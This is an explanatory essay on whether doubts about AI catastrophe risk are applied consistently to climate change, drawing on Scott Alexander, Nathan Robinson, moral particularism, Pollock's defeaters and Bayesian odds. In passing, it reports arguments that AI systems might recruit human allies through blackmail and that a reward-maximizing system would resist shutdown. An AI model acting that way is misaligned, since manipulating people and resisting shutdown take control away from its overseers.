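# Consistent standards of evidence when doubting risks: the comparison of AI risk and climate change

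## What is the consistency test for doubts about risk?

The consistency test checks whether a person who doubts one claim for a particular reason also applies that reason to other claims it fits. People who doubt a warning usually give a reason, and it often fits other warnings too, including some they accept. In disputes about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), the other claim is often global warming.

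Suppose a woman says she rejects AI risk because it rests on predictions about the far future. A friend asks whether she doubts global warming for the same reason, since its worst harms also lie decades ahead. She might answer that warming has already begun and has been measured with thermometers. She might say that she doesn't much trust climate forecasts for 2100 either. Or she might admit that distance in time was not her real reason for rejecting AI risk.

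Her remark and his question contain all the parts of the test. Her ground for doubt is the feature she cites against the claim she doubts, which is that it rests on predictions about the far future. Global warming is the comparison claim, the second claim to which her friend applies that ground. She offers the thermometers as a relevant difference, meaning a difference between the two claims that explains why the ground weakens one more than the other.

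She doubts the AI catastrophe claim, which is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. The global warming claim is that greenhouse gases from human activity are heating the Earth and will keep heating it, with serious harm, if emissions continue. Both claims have milder and stronger versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is near the strong end for AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that life on Earth will end if the AI companies succeed in building something smarter than humans at everything.

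The thermometer answer is a good one, but it changes her objection. She first objected to a claim that rests on predictions about the far future, and she now objects to a claim that rests only on such predictions. Her friend can test the new objection on another case. Few people doubt that the Sun will one day swell and scorch the Earth, though nobody has measurements of that. She will probably reply that astronomers have a well-tested theory of how stars age. Her objection is then that there is no tested theory of dangerous AI, which is much more serious than her first objection. Much of the test's value lies in finding the reasons that move people, which are often not the first ones they give.

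A doubter can also check whether the risk has the feature they object to. In *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for debate about how to do the most good), one participant puts the chance that AI or biological threats will upend civilisation above 20%, and expects it within 20 to 30 years. For someone with that view, the objection that forecasts reach too far into the future applies more to climate projections than to AI.

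### Alexander's 2014 essay

The modern version of the test comes from *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The test detects what he named an isolated demand for rigor, which is a strict standard that someone applies only to claims they dislike.

His first example is Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Alexander imagines him as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus explains that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought, and he rides off while the rancher is still thinking of a reply. Later he takes the proceeds to a bank and expects the banker to recognise him next week as the depositor. The problem is that he applies the theory only when it helps him, not that he holds it. Someone could live by the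 theory and give up property altogether, or admire it as a scholar and still respect other people's property.

The Science Czar is an imaginary official who decides what science has settled. Economists bring him a study in which a minimum wage helps the economy, with p < 0.05, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the wage had no effect. He calls the threshold shoddy and wants p < 0.01. After they spend five years getting it, he objects that the study is only correlational. The governments of the world then split their countries in half for a ten-year randomized trial. The minimum wage comes out well again, but the Czar starts to worry about publication bias, since other teams may have run the same trial and never published their dull results. Then someone reports that a minimum wage seemed to make things slightly worse at six restaurants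 in Podunk, Ohio, and the Czar declares the question closed, even though the trend was not statistically significant.

Each of the Czar's complaints about the economists was reasonable, and Alexander says he has a huge amount of sympathy with the first. The fault appears only when we compare the Czar's treatment of the trial with his treatment of the restaurants. Similarly, a demand for better evidence about AI risk can be sound on its own and still be part of a pattern of uneven standards.

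*Getting Eulered*, a companion post, gives the background to the example of Mormonism. It retells an old story, which Alexander concedes is very likely false, in which the mathematician Leonhard Euler humiliated the atheist Denis Diderot at the Russian court by reciting a formula and concluding that God exists. Diderot knew no algebra and could not reply. Alexander worries about what anyone in Diderot's position can do with a mathematical argument they are unable to check. His example is a chapter by Timothy and Lydia McGrew on the resurrection of Jesus, which uses Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence, to argue for the Gospel accounts. Checking such an argument directly is slow, and *Bad Apologetics on Bayes* describes a nine-hour video discussion of the chapter.

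Alexander knew enough probability to answer the McGrews on their own terms. He writes that if he had not, he would have checked whether their argument worked equally well for Mormonism, "the control group for Christianity". In a drug trial, the control group gets no drug, so if those patients recover just as often, the drug did not cause the recoveries. Mormonism has its own miracles and named witnesses. If the McGrews' method made those miracles look about as probable as the resurrection, a Christian who rejects Mormonism would have reason to distrust the method, even without following the mathematics. The McGrews' argument is a reason to believe something, so the test works on reasons for belief as well as reasons for doubt.

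Alexander draws a question from these cases: "is your interlocutor equally willing to apply their complex mathematical argument to everything else". A strict doubter passes this test if he is equally strict about everything else. Alexander has no quarrel with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi criticizes everything for its lack of statistical rigor.

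Alexander is less careful about what to conclude when the answer is no. He worries that people who demand rigor in only one place are "just out to steal cows", which is a guess about their motives. The guess will sometimes be right, but the woman at dinner may simply never have compared AI with global warming, and experiments have examined how common that kind of inconsistency is. Her friend has found only that she doesn't apply her reason consistently.

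### Hypocrisy, proving too much and analogy

Three older moves in argument look so much like the consistency test that people often slip from one into another.

The charge of hypocrisy, or tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), answers an argument by pointing at the arguer's own behaviour. Al Gore ended *An Inconvenient Truth* by advising readers to use less energy at home and to fly less, and critics replied that he did not follow his own advice. Scott Aikin's *The Significance of Al Gore’s Purported Hypocrisy* (2009) recounts that the broadcaster Rush Limbaugh was mocking Gore's gas guzzler as early as 1993. Gore's car has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. Some charges of hypocrisy are slightly relevant, though. Aikin's *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008) classed the textbook version as a fallacy of relevance, but allowed that hypocrisy can count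 against a speaker's sincerity or competence, or suggest that the advice is impracticable. Aikin thought that the charges against Gore, properly understood, helped him.

The consistency test examines whether a person applies his grounds for doubt evenly, whatever his conduct. A man who flies every week, believes in global warming and doubts AI risk can still pass. Heraclitus's bank deposit matters only because it reveals a belief in lasting identity that he denies to the ranchers. The test can easily slip into tu quoque. "You believe in global warming, so who are you to doubt AI risk?" attacks the doubter's standing without examining his grounds. According to an article in Scientific American, hypocrisy charges in general tend to cut short rational examination of what the person said.

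A related objection is that an argument proves too much. Alexander's example in *Proving Too Much* (2013) is someone who says that you cannot be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, you cannot disbelieve in Bigfoot either. The objection works because both sides take Bigfoot to be a myth, and an argument that leads to a falsehood as readily as to its intended conclusion is flawed. The consistency test needs only a second claim that the doubter treats differently, even if the two sides disagree about whether that claim is true.

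The consistency test and the charge of proving too much give different results for a man who rejects both AI risk and global warming because both rest on predictions about the far future. He passes the consistency test because he treats both the same way. A critic can still say his reason proves too much, since it would also rule out a claim backed by more than a century of physics and measurement, but that critic must then defend climate science, which the friend at dinner never had to do. Pointing to a relevant difference between the cases is a good answer to either challenge. For example, one reader of *Proving Too Much* objected that people can check alleged Bigfoot hairs and footprints, while no such check settles anything about a deity.

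An ordinary argument from analogy compares the two things themselves. The blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?* notes that activists in both fields speak of doom and that the public has heard both warnings. Its writer suspects that both are primarily policy problems, held back more by a lack of political will than by a lack of technical solutions. The strength of such an argument depends on how similar the two things are, and AI risk and climate change differ in many ways, including that carbon dioxide does not pursue goals.

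Most of those differences don't weaken the consistency test, because the two claims need to share only the feature that the doubter cites. *By Parity of Reasoning* (Woods and Hudak, 1989) calls this kind of argument a meta-argument, which claims that two other arguments stand or fall together because they have the same underlying structure. On its account, a dissimilarity matters only if it affects whether the argument holds. In the paper's example, a father who gives pocket money to one young son, Bobby, owes some to his other son, Billy, if other things are equal. They are not equal if Billy has been naughty, but it makes no difference that Billy is shorter. In the dinner conversation, the difference between software and gases is irrelevant, like Billy's height, while the thermometers are relevant, like his behaviour.

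### What the test leaves open

If the woman can find no relevant difference and gives up her ground, she has lost one reason for doubting the AI catastrophe claim but gained no reason to believe it. Her doubt may still be correct. A reader of *Proving Too Much* quoted a distinction from the book *Good and Real*: invalidating an argument removes it as a reason for its conclusion, but the conclusion may be true for other reasons. The case for AI catastrophe also has gaps that don't depend on the comparison with climate change. Lawfare, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares, found their thesis unproven because it depends on three questions they do not settle: how hard alignment is (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

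Someone who trusts climate forecasts but doubts AI risk can restore consistency by taking AI more seriously or by taking climate forecasts less seriously. The test doesn't tell her which to do. *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses the general point that if you reject the conclusion of a valid argument, you can always reject a premise. *AI models and their "knowledge" of climate change* (2026), a post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, expresses high confidence that carbon dioxide levels are rising but low confidence in model projections of specific temperatures for 2100. Comparing AI risk with climate forecasts won't persuade that writer to take AI more seriously.

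Appeals to consistency can also rely on a premise that the test does not supply. The Ethics Centre calls climate the stronger known risk and AI the more uncertain but potentially dominant one, and says that acting on the first while largely ignoring the second is "not principled". But that difference in certainty could in principle justify some of the gap in action. The Centre's case for acting on AI may be strong, but it depends on a separate premise about how bad and how irreversible the worst outcome would be.

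Believers in AI risk have to face the same question about their own standards, and it was raised in one of the first comments under *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*. The commenter was surprised that Alexander had spared Yudkowsky, who in the commenter's view follows the scientific method everywhere except in quantum mechanics, where he champions the many-worlds interpretation. Others replied that Yudkowsky uses one standard throughout, Bayesian reasoning, and treats the scientific method as an approximation of it, much as an engineer uses Newton's laws for a bullet while knowing that Einstein's are more accurate. Another commenter objected that the rules of science exist because people fool themselves, so someone who sets them aside for a favourite theory drops them where he needs them most. The dispute was not about AI, but the case for AI catastrophe also relies on careful reasoning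 where no experiment can decide.

One participant in *The most important climate change uncertainty* is a closer case. He gives civilisation a better than 20% chance of upheaval from AI or biological threats, but denies that climate change is a comparable risk, partly because at least some economic models would then predict a fall in living standards. Someone applying the test would ask him which model produces his figure for AI. He could answer that climate economists have built models and found no collapse, which is evidence, whereas AI has no comparable body of models, so the lack of a modelled collapse means little. That is a reasonable distinction, though many doubters count the same lack of models against AI risk.

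## When does a reason for doubting one claim apply to another?

A reason for doubting one claim applies to another if the second claim has the same feature and nothing else about it changes how much the feature matters. The friend at dinner squeezed this thought into a single question. At full length his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. She doubts claim A because A has feature Y.
2. She offers Y as a general reason, one that doesn't depend on A in particular.
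3. The comparison claim, B, has Y to the same degree.
4. No relevant difference separates A and B.
5. So Y gives her the same reason to doubt B.

The four premises together imply the conclusion, so a doubter who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one premise. A dispute about the writer Nathan Robinson shows how a premise can be false.

In Jacobin's *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* (2022), Garrison Lovely urged socialists to care about the far future and mentioned the danger from AI. Nathan Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, replied to Lovely's tweet about the article. A Substack post, *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk Is That It Sounds Like Science Fiction*, then accused him of having no argument beyond the one in its title. The post applies the same reasoning to dangers that Robinson believes in. Climate change above 5 degrees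 and nuclear war also sound like science fiction, so by the same reasoning neither would be worth worrying about.

### What Robinson wrote

The words "sounds like science fiction" are the critic's. Robinson set out his own view at length in *Defective Altruism* (2022), an attack on effective altruism, the movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on how AI systems might recruit human allies through blackmail and promises, and the philosopher Toby Ord on why a system that maximizes reward would resist being shut down. Robinson comments that all this "just reads like (very creative!) dystopian fiction".

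So the critic had some grounds, but Robinson's main complaint in the essay is that the warnings about AI "do not contain demonstrations that such a technology is possible". People who warn about AI often compare it with nuclear weapons before anyone had built them, and he rejects the comparison. Early scientists may have disagreed about whether a bomb was feasible, he writes, but those who thought it was could explain how to build one. He calls the assumptions behind the AI warnings closer to prophecy or speculative fiction than to science, and by "fiction" he seems to mean an unsupported claim.

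Robinson therefore has two possible grounds for doubt, the resemblance to fiction and the missing demonstration. The critic tests the first, but Robinson relies mostly on the second. The first premise often fails in this way, when a tester mistakes a phrase the doubter used for her reason. Quoting the doubter accurately doesn't fully solve the problem, because people misreport their own reasons, as the woman at dinner did. It helps to ask whether the doubt would remain if the feature went away. Judging by the essay, if AI catastrophe stopped sounding like fiction, Robinson would still want to know how anyone could build such an AI.

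### Why reasons generalise

Suppose an engineer says that a bridge is unsafe because its bolts are rusty, but that the same rust on an identical bridge is nothing to worry about. We would conclude that rust is not her reason, or is only part of it. If a feature weakens the support for one claim, it should weaken the support for any other claim that rests on the same kind of evidence in the same way, because otherwise citing that feature would not explain the doubt.

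Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to defend moral particularism, objects to this. Brad Hooker's *Introduction* to a collection about Dancy credits him with bringing two ideas into mainstream discussion. One is that moral reasoning works well, perhaps better, without universal principles. The other is holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour of something in one setting and be irrelevant, or even count against it, in another.

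Dancy gives the example of a ball that looks red to you. Normally, that is a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the ball is blue. A holist could defend Robinson in the same way, by saying that resemblance to fiction counts against AI catastrophe but not against nuclear war, and that no law of reasoning requires it to count against both.

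That would defeat the second premise if the holist didn't also have to explain why a reason fails. In the example, we know the usual reason fails because you took the drug. Dancy calls a fact that cancels a reason a disabler, and one that only weakens a reason an attenuator. A doubter who appeals to holism should be able to say what disables her reason in the case of the comparison claim, and that would be a relevant difference. A good judge may be able to see that a reason has lost its force before she can say why, but a doubter who relies on this gives the other person nothing to check.

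Roger Crisp's *Ethics without reasons?* objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. Applied to the ball, the objection would be that its looking red matters only because things usually look the colour they are, and that the deeper reason, to go by whatever reliably indicates the colour, is the same with or without the drug. Crisp expects any plausible particularism of this kind to end up close to the generalism it opposes. He also finds it hard to see how some reasons could vary, such as an animal's suffering as a reason against the act that causes it.

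In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock imagines hearing from Herbert that not all swans are white. We would naturally say that we believe it because Herbert told us, but that leaves out two premises, that Herbert is an ornithologist and that ornithologists are reliable about birds. With those premises included, the same reasoning applies to what any other ornithologist tells us about birds, while the short version gives us no reason to believe whatever the next person says.

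"It sounds like science fiction" may be short for a fuller reason: novelists choose events for drama rather than probability, so a danger that comes only from novels has no evidence behind it. This reason can be applied to other risks without difficulty. It doesn't cast doubt on the risk of nuclear war, which also appears in novels, because the evidence for that risk includes the world's arsenals.

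### The same feature, to the same degree

According to the critic, Robinson doubts AI risk because it sounds like science fiction. Nuclear war is a good comparison on this point, because H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. The critic adds that GPT-3, an early large language model, would have sounded like science fiction when the critic's parents were children. Anyone who dismissed AI risk purely for how it sounds would have to explain why atomic bombs and GPT-3 became real.

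The comparison is much weaker when the ground for doubt is the missing demonstration. Nuclear weapons exist, and they destroyed two cities in 1945. The critic writes that nuclear war has never happened, which is true only of a war in which both sides use the bomb. Extreme warming is an intermediate case. Physicists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat, but it is uncertain whether emissions and the climate's response will push warming past 5 degrees. So the third premise is true of one ground and false, or partly false, of the other.

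To test Robinson's actual reason for doubt, the critic needed something that Robinson accepts although nobody has shown how to do it. One possible example is in *Defective Altruism*, where he suspects that within decades programs will write new Beatles songs that listeners can't tell from the originals. He came to suspect this after an image generator impressed him with its pictures of cars in the style of the architect Antoni Gaudí, so he was extrapolating from pictures to something nobody had yet demonstrated. Yet a little earlier he laughs at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, for supporting its own case with the fact that computers are getting much better at drawing cats in hoodies.

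Robinson can reasonably answer that making songs is a far smaller step from making pictures than taking over the world is. But then he can object only that people extrapolate too far from present systems, not that they extrapolate at all, and he would have to say roughly how far is too far.

*Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (Robinson and Torres, 2023) discusses a similar reason for doubt. Émile Torres is a historian and critic of longtermism, the view that gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. Torres argues that we are clueless about the world a thousand or a billion years from now, and that we should therefore focus more on problems we are not clueless about, such as poverty and climate change. Yet earlier in the conversation, Torres says that even if we phased out fossil fuels this century, the effects of climate change would last for perhaps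 10,000 years.

Someone can consistently accept a forecast of what carbon dioxide will do over ten millennia and doubt a forecast of what people will build in that time. The first is mostly a matter of chemistry and geology, while the second depends on choices and inventions that nobody can foresee. The reason for doubt is then the dependence on unforeseeable human choices rather than the distance in time. That reason also applies to some climate forecasts for 2100, because they depend on how much fuel people will burn.

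The fourth premise, that no relevant difference separates the two claims, is harder to establish than it seems. Any two claims differ in endless ways, so the tester can't check every difference. He knows only that he has looked and found none that matters. Pollock would call the inference from this to "there is none" defeasible, meaning that new information can force us to give up the conclusion even though the premises still hold. The fourth premise is therefore more accurately stated as a challenge to the doubter, who may know of a relevant difference that the tester missed.

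### One reason among several

Even if all four premises are true, the doubter has to doubt the comparison claim outright only if her reason for doubt is sufficient, meaning that it would be enough by itself. If her reason is contributory, it counts against both claims, but the other evidence may still favour one of them.

W. D. Ross held a similar position in ethics. He thought that certain features, such as having made a promise, always create some duty, although a more important duty can override it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as a generalist about these partial duties and a particularist about what a person should do overall. A careful doubter can similarly say that reliance on long-range forecasts counts against both AI catastrophe and global warming, but that other evidence for global warming easily outweighs it.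 How much this reason should lower her belief in each claim depends on the other evidence, and working it out takes some arithmetic.

A doubter can't treat a reason as enough to dismiss one claim but only as grounds for caution about another. Suppose a man says AI catastrophe is nonsense because forecasts are unreliable, but treats the same problem in climate forecasts only as a reason for caution. He has given the same reason more weight against AI risk. Someone testing his consistency can ask whether unreliable forecasts would be enough to dismiss AI risk if he had no other reason. If not, he should say what his other reasons are.

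Besides the missing demonstration, Robinson objects that the warnings rely on made-up probabilities, that AI doesn't understand what it is doing, and that talk of doom distracts from forged videos and lost jobs. That last objection may justify spending money differently, but it isn't a reason to think the warnings are false.

### Undercutting and rebutting reasons

How many other claims a reason for doubt applies to also depends on what it counts against. Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater, his word for information that can make us give up a conclusion. One kind, a rebutting defeater, is a reason to think the conclusion false. If we have seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white, then seeing a black swan in Australia gives us a rebutting defeater.

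Herbert says that not all swans are white. If a reliable man called Simon then tells us that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's word no longer supports his claim, so Simon's remark is an undercutting reason. It gives us no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert may still be right by luck. But if Herbert's word was our only evidence against the rule that all swans are white, we can go back to believing the rule.

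Simon's remark applies to everything else Herbert tells us about birds, whereas the black swan is hardly evidence about herons. Undercutting reasons tend to spread to other claims that share the same source or method, while rebutting reasons usually apply only to the claim they were about. Among the arguments for a single claim, though, rebutting reasons apply more widely. The black swan counts against every argument that all swans are white, while Simon's remark weakens only the support that came through Herbert and would not affect the same testimony from a second ornithologist.

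This matters for the comparison with climate change because a claim can have several independent lines of evidence. On Pollock's account, a conclusion survives as long as at least one argument for it remains undefeated. If someone showed that computer forecasts of complicated systems deserve no trust, that would undercut the climate forecasts but not the thermometer records or the laboratory physics of carbon dioxide. If AI catastrophe had only forecasts behind it, the same finding would leave it without support. A doubter could therefore apply the same reason to both claims and still believe only the one about climate change.

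Robinson's remarks include both kinds of reason. The resemblance to fiction is at most an undercutting reason. He suggests that people easily assume they should worry about an AI takeover because it is nightmarish to contemplate, which would explain the worry without showing that it is mistaken. His claim that AI doesn't understand what it is doing is closer to a rebutting reason, since it is meant to show that AI is not the sort of thing that could outwit us. That claim may be wrong, but it doesn't apply to warheads or carbon dioxide, and Robinson could still make it even if the critic were right about science fiction.

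Philosophers disagree about whether an undercutting reason works by itself. Scott Sturgeon holds that it works only together with the person's beliefs about what her belief rests on. On that view, Simon's remark gives someone a reason for doubt only if she thinks she got her belief from Herbert. Casullo (2018) rejects this and defends Pollock in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. The dispute matters for climate change because many people who accept global warming couldn't say whether they do so because of models, measurements or the word of scientists. If Sturgeon is right, an attack on models may not give them any reason for doubt until they work out what their belief rests on.

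### Three consistent replies

Suppose someone thinks a reason is sufficient for doubting one claim, and a person testing her reasoning finds a comparison claim to which the same reason seems to apply. She is then inclined to believe three things that can't all be true: that a claim deserves no belief if the reason applies to it and nothing exempts it, that the reason applies to the comparison claim and nothing exempts it, and that the comparison claim deserves belief. She can restore consistency by giving up the reason, by naming a relevant difference between the two claims, or by doubting the comparison claim as well.

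Any two of her three beliefs make an argument against the third, so she can't use the test to decide which to give up. Pollock discusses a puzzle with the same structure. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, you have an excellent argument for each ticket that it will lose, yet you know that one will win. If you combine that knowledge with the predictions that any 999,999 of the tickets will lose, you have an argument that the remaining ticket will win. Pollock argues that because the tickets are all alike, you shouldn't conclude that any particular ticket will lose, only that it very likely will.

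A doubter usually has better evidence for some of her three beliefs than for others, which helps her decide which one to give up. A climatologist with thirty years of data should drop a reason for doubt that would make her disbelieve the data. But someone who believes in extreme warming because of a headline, and whose reason for doubt has proved reliable on other questions, might reasonably begin to doubt extreme warming.

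Philosophers of ethics have faced this question in the debate over "companions in guilt". J. L. Mackie argued that moral requirements would have to be categorical, meaning that they bind people whatever those people want. He thought such a property was too strange to exist, and concluded that there are no moral requirements. Defenders of morality answered with the parity argument. They argued that the reasons we have to believe what the evidence supports are categorical too, so Mackie's reasoning would rule them out as well. Since we surely do have reasons to believe things, they concluded that his reasoning must be faulty. This strategy is attractive because both sides can examine the consequences of Mackie's reasoning without first settling whether categorical requirements are strange.

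Mackie's sympathizers have used two of the three replies. Christopher Cowie names a difference, arguing that moral reasons and reasons for belief are not alike in the way the argument requires. Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer accept the result and give up categorical reasons for belief too. Yili Zhou and Rhys Borchert defend the parity argument against all three philosophers. But *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes that such objections will do little to persuade people who already disbelieve in categorical reasons of any kind. Those people are in the same position as the writer on Judith Curry's blog, who already distrusts climate projections. Robinson is easier to challenge this way, because he cares a great deal about climate change.

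People resist dropping a reason for doubt more than they should, because doing so can look like losing. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, drew on joint work with Erik Krabbe that treats argument as a dialogue in which two parties take on and retract commitments. In their scheme, the rules for retraction vary with the type of dialogue and the type of commitment, since asserting something is different from conceding it for the sake of discussion. On this view, the woman at dinner is free to retract "it rests on predictions about the far future", but she then can't use it against nuclear fusion next week, and she has to re-examine any other conclusions she based on it.

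Walton and Krabbe also describe "dark-side commitments", which a person holds without having stated them or perhaps noticed them. They call bringing these commitments into the open the "maieutic" function of dialogue. The case of the dying Sun did this for the woman's trust in well-tested theories. Her friend should therefore welcome a retraction. If he treats it as a victory, the conversation becomes a quarrel. Walton explains several fallacies as shifts of this kind, from one type of dialogue to another.

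### When a late difference is an excuse

Naming a difference is the easiest of the three replies to abuse, since a clever person can always find one. But a difference can still be a good answer when someone thinks of it late, as the woman at dinner did when she thought of thermometers only after her friend had asked about global warming. The question is whether she would have accepted the difference before she knew which claim it would protect from doubt. Nobody can check this directly, but she can state the difference as a rule that mentions neither AI nor climate change and see whether she is willing to apply it to a third case.

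Robinson and Torres think William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, was making an excuse when he argued that it can be right to take a lucrative job at a petrochemical company and give the salary away. His reason was that somebody less generous would otherwise take the job and the company would do the same harm. The same reasoning could apply to a concentration camp guard whose place might otherwise go to a sadist. MacAskill's answer, as Robinson reports it in *Defective Altruism*, is that the guard's job is reprehensible while the petrochemical job is only morally controversial. Torres finds the distinction poorly motivated, and Robinson can't see how one draws the line. In their view, MacAskill judges the two jobs differently without giving a fact that explains why. He could have said, for instance, that the guard takes part in the killing himself, which would at least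 be a difference someone could test on other jobs.

Robinson's own distinction between AI and nuclear weapons does better on this score, because he can state it as a rule that mentions neither: we shouldn't believe warnings about a future technology until someone can explain how to build it. The rule also counts against things he likes, such as the Beatles songs, which is some evidence that he didn't design it for this case. But it may not be a good rule. Readers who followed it in 1914 would have ignored Wells's atomic bombs. Robinson could accept that, since nobody then had much evidence that such bombs were possible, but his rule can allow very little warning of a real danger. His reason for doubting AI risk could also stop applying, since he was describing the state of the argument in 2022 and engineers may learn to explain what they couldn't explain then.

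Near the end of the Substack post, the critic guesses that Robinson sees no reason to think superintelligence will ever exist. The critic responds by citing the pace of recent progress, surveys of AI researchers and a long report forecasting when superintelligence will arrive. This evidence is open to the usual objections, and the comparison with nuclear war doesn't strengthen it.

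## How much should a shared reason for doubt lower belief in each claim?

A shared reason for doubt should weaken the same kind of evidence equally for both claims. It can still leave one claim almost certain and the other improbable if the first has more evidence of other kinds. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which belief in each claim should fall.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 10 on a claim mean one chance that it is true for every ten that it is false, which is a probability of one in eleven, or about 9%. A person's prior odds are her odds before she considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* gives the rule in one line:

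posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior odds are her odds after she has considered the evidence. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, extends the rule to several pieces of evidence with an example. Someone draws a ball from one of two boxes without knowing which box she has. One box is thirteen times as likely as the other to yield a white ball, so if she starts at even odds, drawing white raises the odds that she has that box to 13 to 1. She puts the ball back, shakes the box and draws white again. She now starts from 13 to 1, and multiplying by 13 again gives 169 to 1.

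She can multiply because the draws are independent. Once we know which box she has, the colour of one ball doesn't help us predict the colour of the next. If she had looked at the same ball twice, the second look would have added nothing. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (2013) shows that two methods for combining evidence in early expert systems both rely on this independence assumption.

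### The same discount, different verdicts

Suppose a town council receives one warning that the local dam will fail within ten years and another that a new pesticide will wipe out the valley's bees. The councillors give each warning prior odds of 1 to 10, and we assume for now that all the lines of evidence are independent. The numbers in this example are made up and are not estimates for climate change or AI.

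| | Dam | Bees |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Surveyors find the wall leaning | × 20 | |
| A laboratory finds weak concrete | × 20 | |
| A small field trial finds some harm | | × 2 |
| A computer model predicts disaster | × 10 | × 10 |
| Posterior odds | 400 to 1 (99.8%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| Posterior odds without the model | 40 to 1 (98%) | 1 to 5 (17%) |

Ruth, one of the councillors, objects that computer models of complicated systems are worthless. If she is right, the models would have predicted disaster whether or not it was coming, so both ratios of 10 fall to 1. She therefore divides both odds by ten, which leaves her nearly sure that the dam will fail and fairly confident that the bees will survive. Her conclusions are consistent because she reduced both odds by the same factor.

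This is hard to see in percentages, because the claim about the dam loses about two points and the claim about the bees loses fifty. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends taking logarithms of the odds to better grasp the strength of evidence, because multiplication then becomes addition. With base-10 logarithms, even odds are 0 and Ruth's objection subtracts 1 from each claim. The dam goes from 2.6 to 1.6, and the bees go from 0.3 to −0.7. Her objection still matters for the dam, because it raises the chance that the dam will hold from 1 in 401 to 1 in 41.

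Martin, another councillor, also says that models are worthless, but he applies this only to the bees. His odds are 400 to 1 for the dam and 1 to 5 for the bees. He is being inconsistent, but nobody could detect this from his verdicts, because they are almost the same as Ruth's. A better test is to ask each of them what odds they would give for the dam if the surveyors and the laboratory withdrew their findings. Ruth would go back to 1 to 10. Martin would say even odds, because he would still multiply his odds by 10 for the dam model.

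Someone might believe in global warming but reject AI catastrophe because she distrusts models. A friend could ask her the same question: what would she think about warming if climate models were the only evidence for it?

A debate about the origin of COVID-19, which Scott Alexander described on his blog Astral Codex Ten, led to a complaint that the two sides had allowed unequally for their own mistakes. Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to public controversies, argued that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Peter Miller argued that it had come from wildlife at a market in Wuhan. Wilf said he could have put the chance that an unusual feature of the virus evolved naturally at 1 in a million, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his analysis. Miller put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear at the market at 1 in 10,000, with no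 such allowance.

The judges chose Miller. Wilf thinks they accepted both numbers as stated and so found Miller's evidence stronger. The judges deny deciding solely on such calculations, but if Wilf is right, they compared a discounted figure with an undiscounted one.

### How many lines of evidence a doubt reaches

A doubt about models affects one line of evidence for each warning. Suppose a councillor says instead that everyone who gathered the evidence is dishonest and would have reported danger whether or not it existed. If that is true, all five ratios fall to 1, and the odds for both warnings return to 1 to 10. The dam warning had far more evidence than the bee warning, but the extra evidence doesn't help when the same doubt applies to all of it.

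Most people who distrust researchers don't think they are all liars. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, describes a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that allows for partial distrust. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random.

Suppose a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one reports danger half the time, whether or not the danger is real. If Ruth thinks a source has an 80% chance of being reliable, she should expect it to report danger 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, a ratio of 9. The ratio falls to 3 at a 50% chance of reliability and to 1 at zero.

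The same calculation helps when two claims have a feature to different degrees. Suppose engineers have checked the dam model against past failures, but nobody has checked the bee model. Ruth might then think the dam model is 80% likely to be reliable and the bee model 50%, and so give them ratios of 9 and 3. She is still being consistent, provided she would trust a bee model with a similar record as much as the dam model.

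It also matters whether the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose the surveyors and the laboratory both relied on the dam's original drawings, the surveyors for where the wall should stand and the laboratory for how strong the concrete should be. If the drawings are wrong, both will report trouble in a sound dam. Once the councillors know about the leaning wall, the concrete result might then deserve a ratio of only 2 instead of 20. The odds that the dam is in trouble drop to 40 to 1 with the model and 4 to 1, or 80%, without it. Much of the claim's apparent resistance to Ruth's objection came from treating two results based on the same drawings as independent.

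A medical witness made this error at the trial of Sally Clark, whom a British jury convicted of murdering her two infants. The witness squared an estimate of the chance of one cot death in a family like hers to get a chance of 1 in 73 million for two. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid because unknown genetic or environmental factors may make a second death in the same family much more likely.

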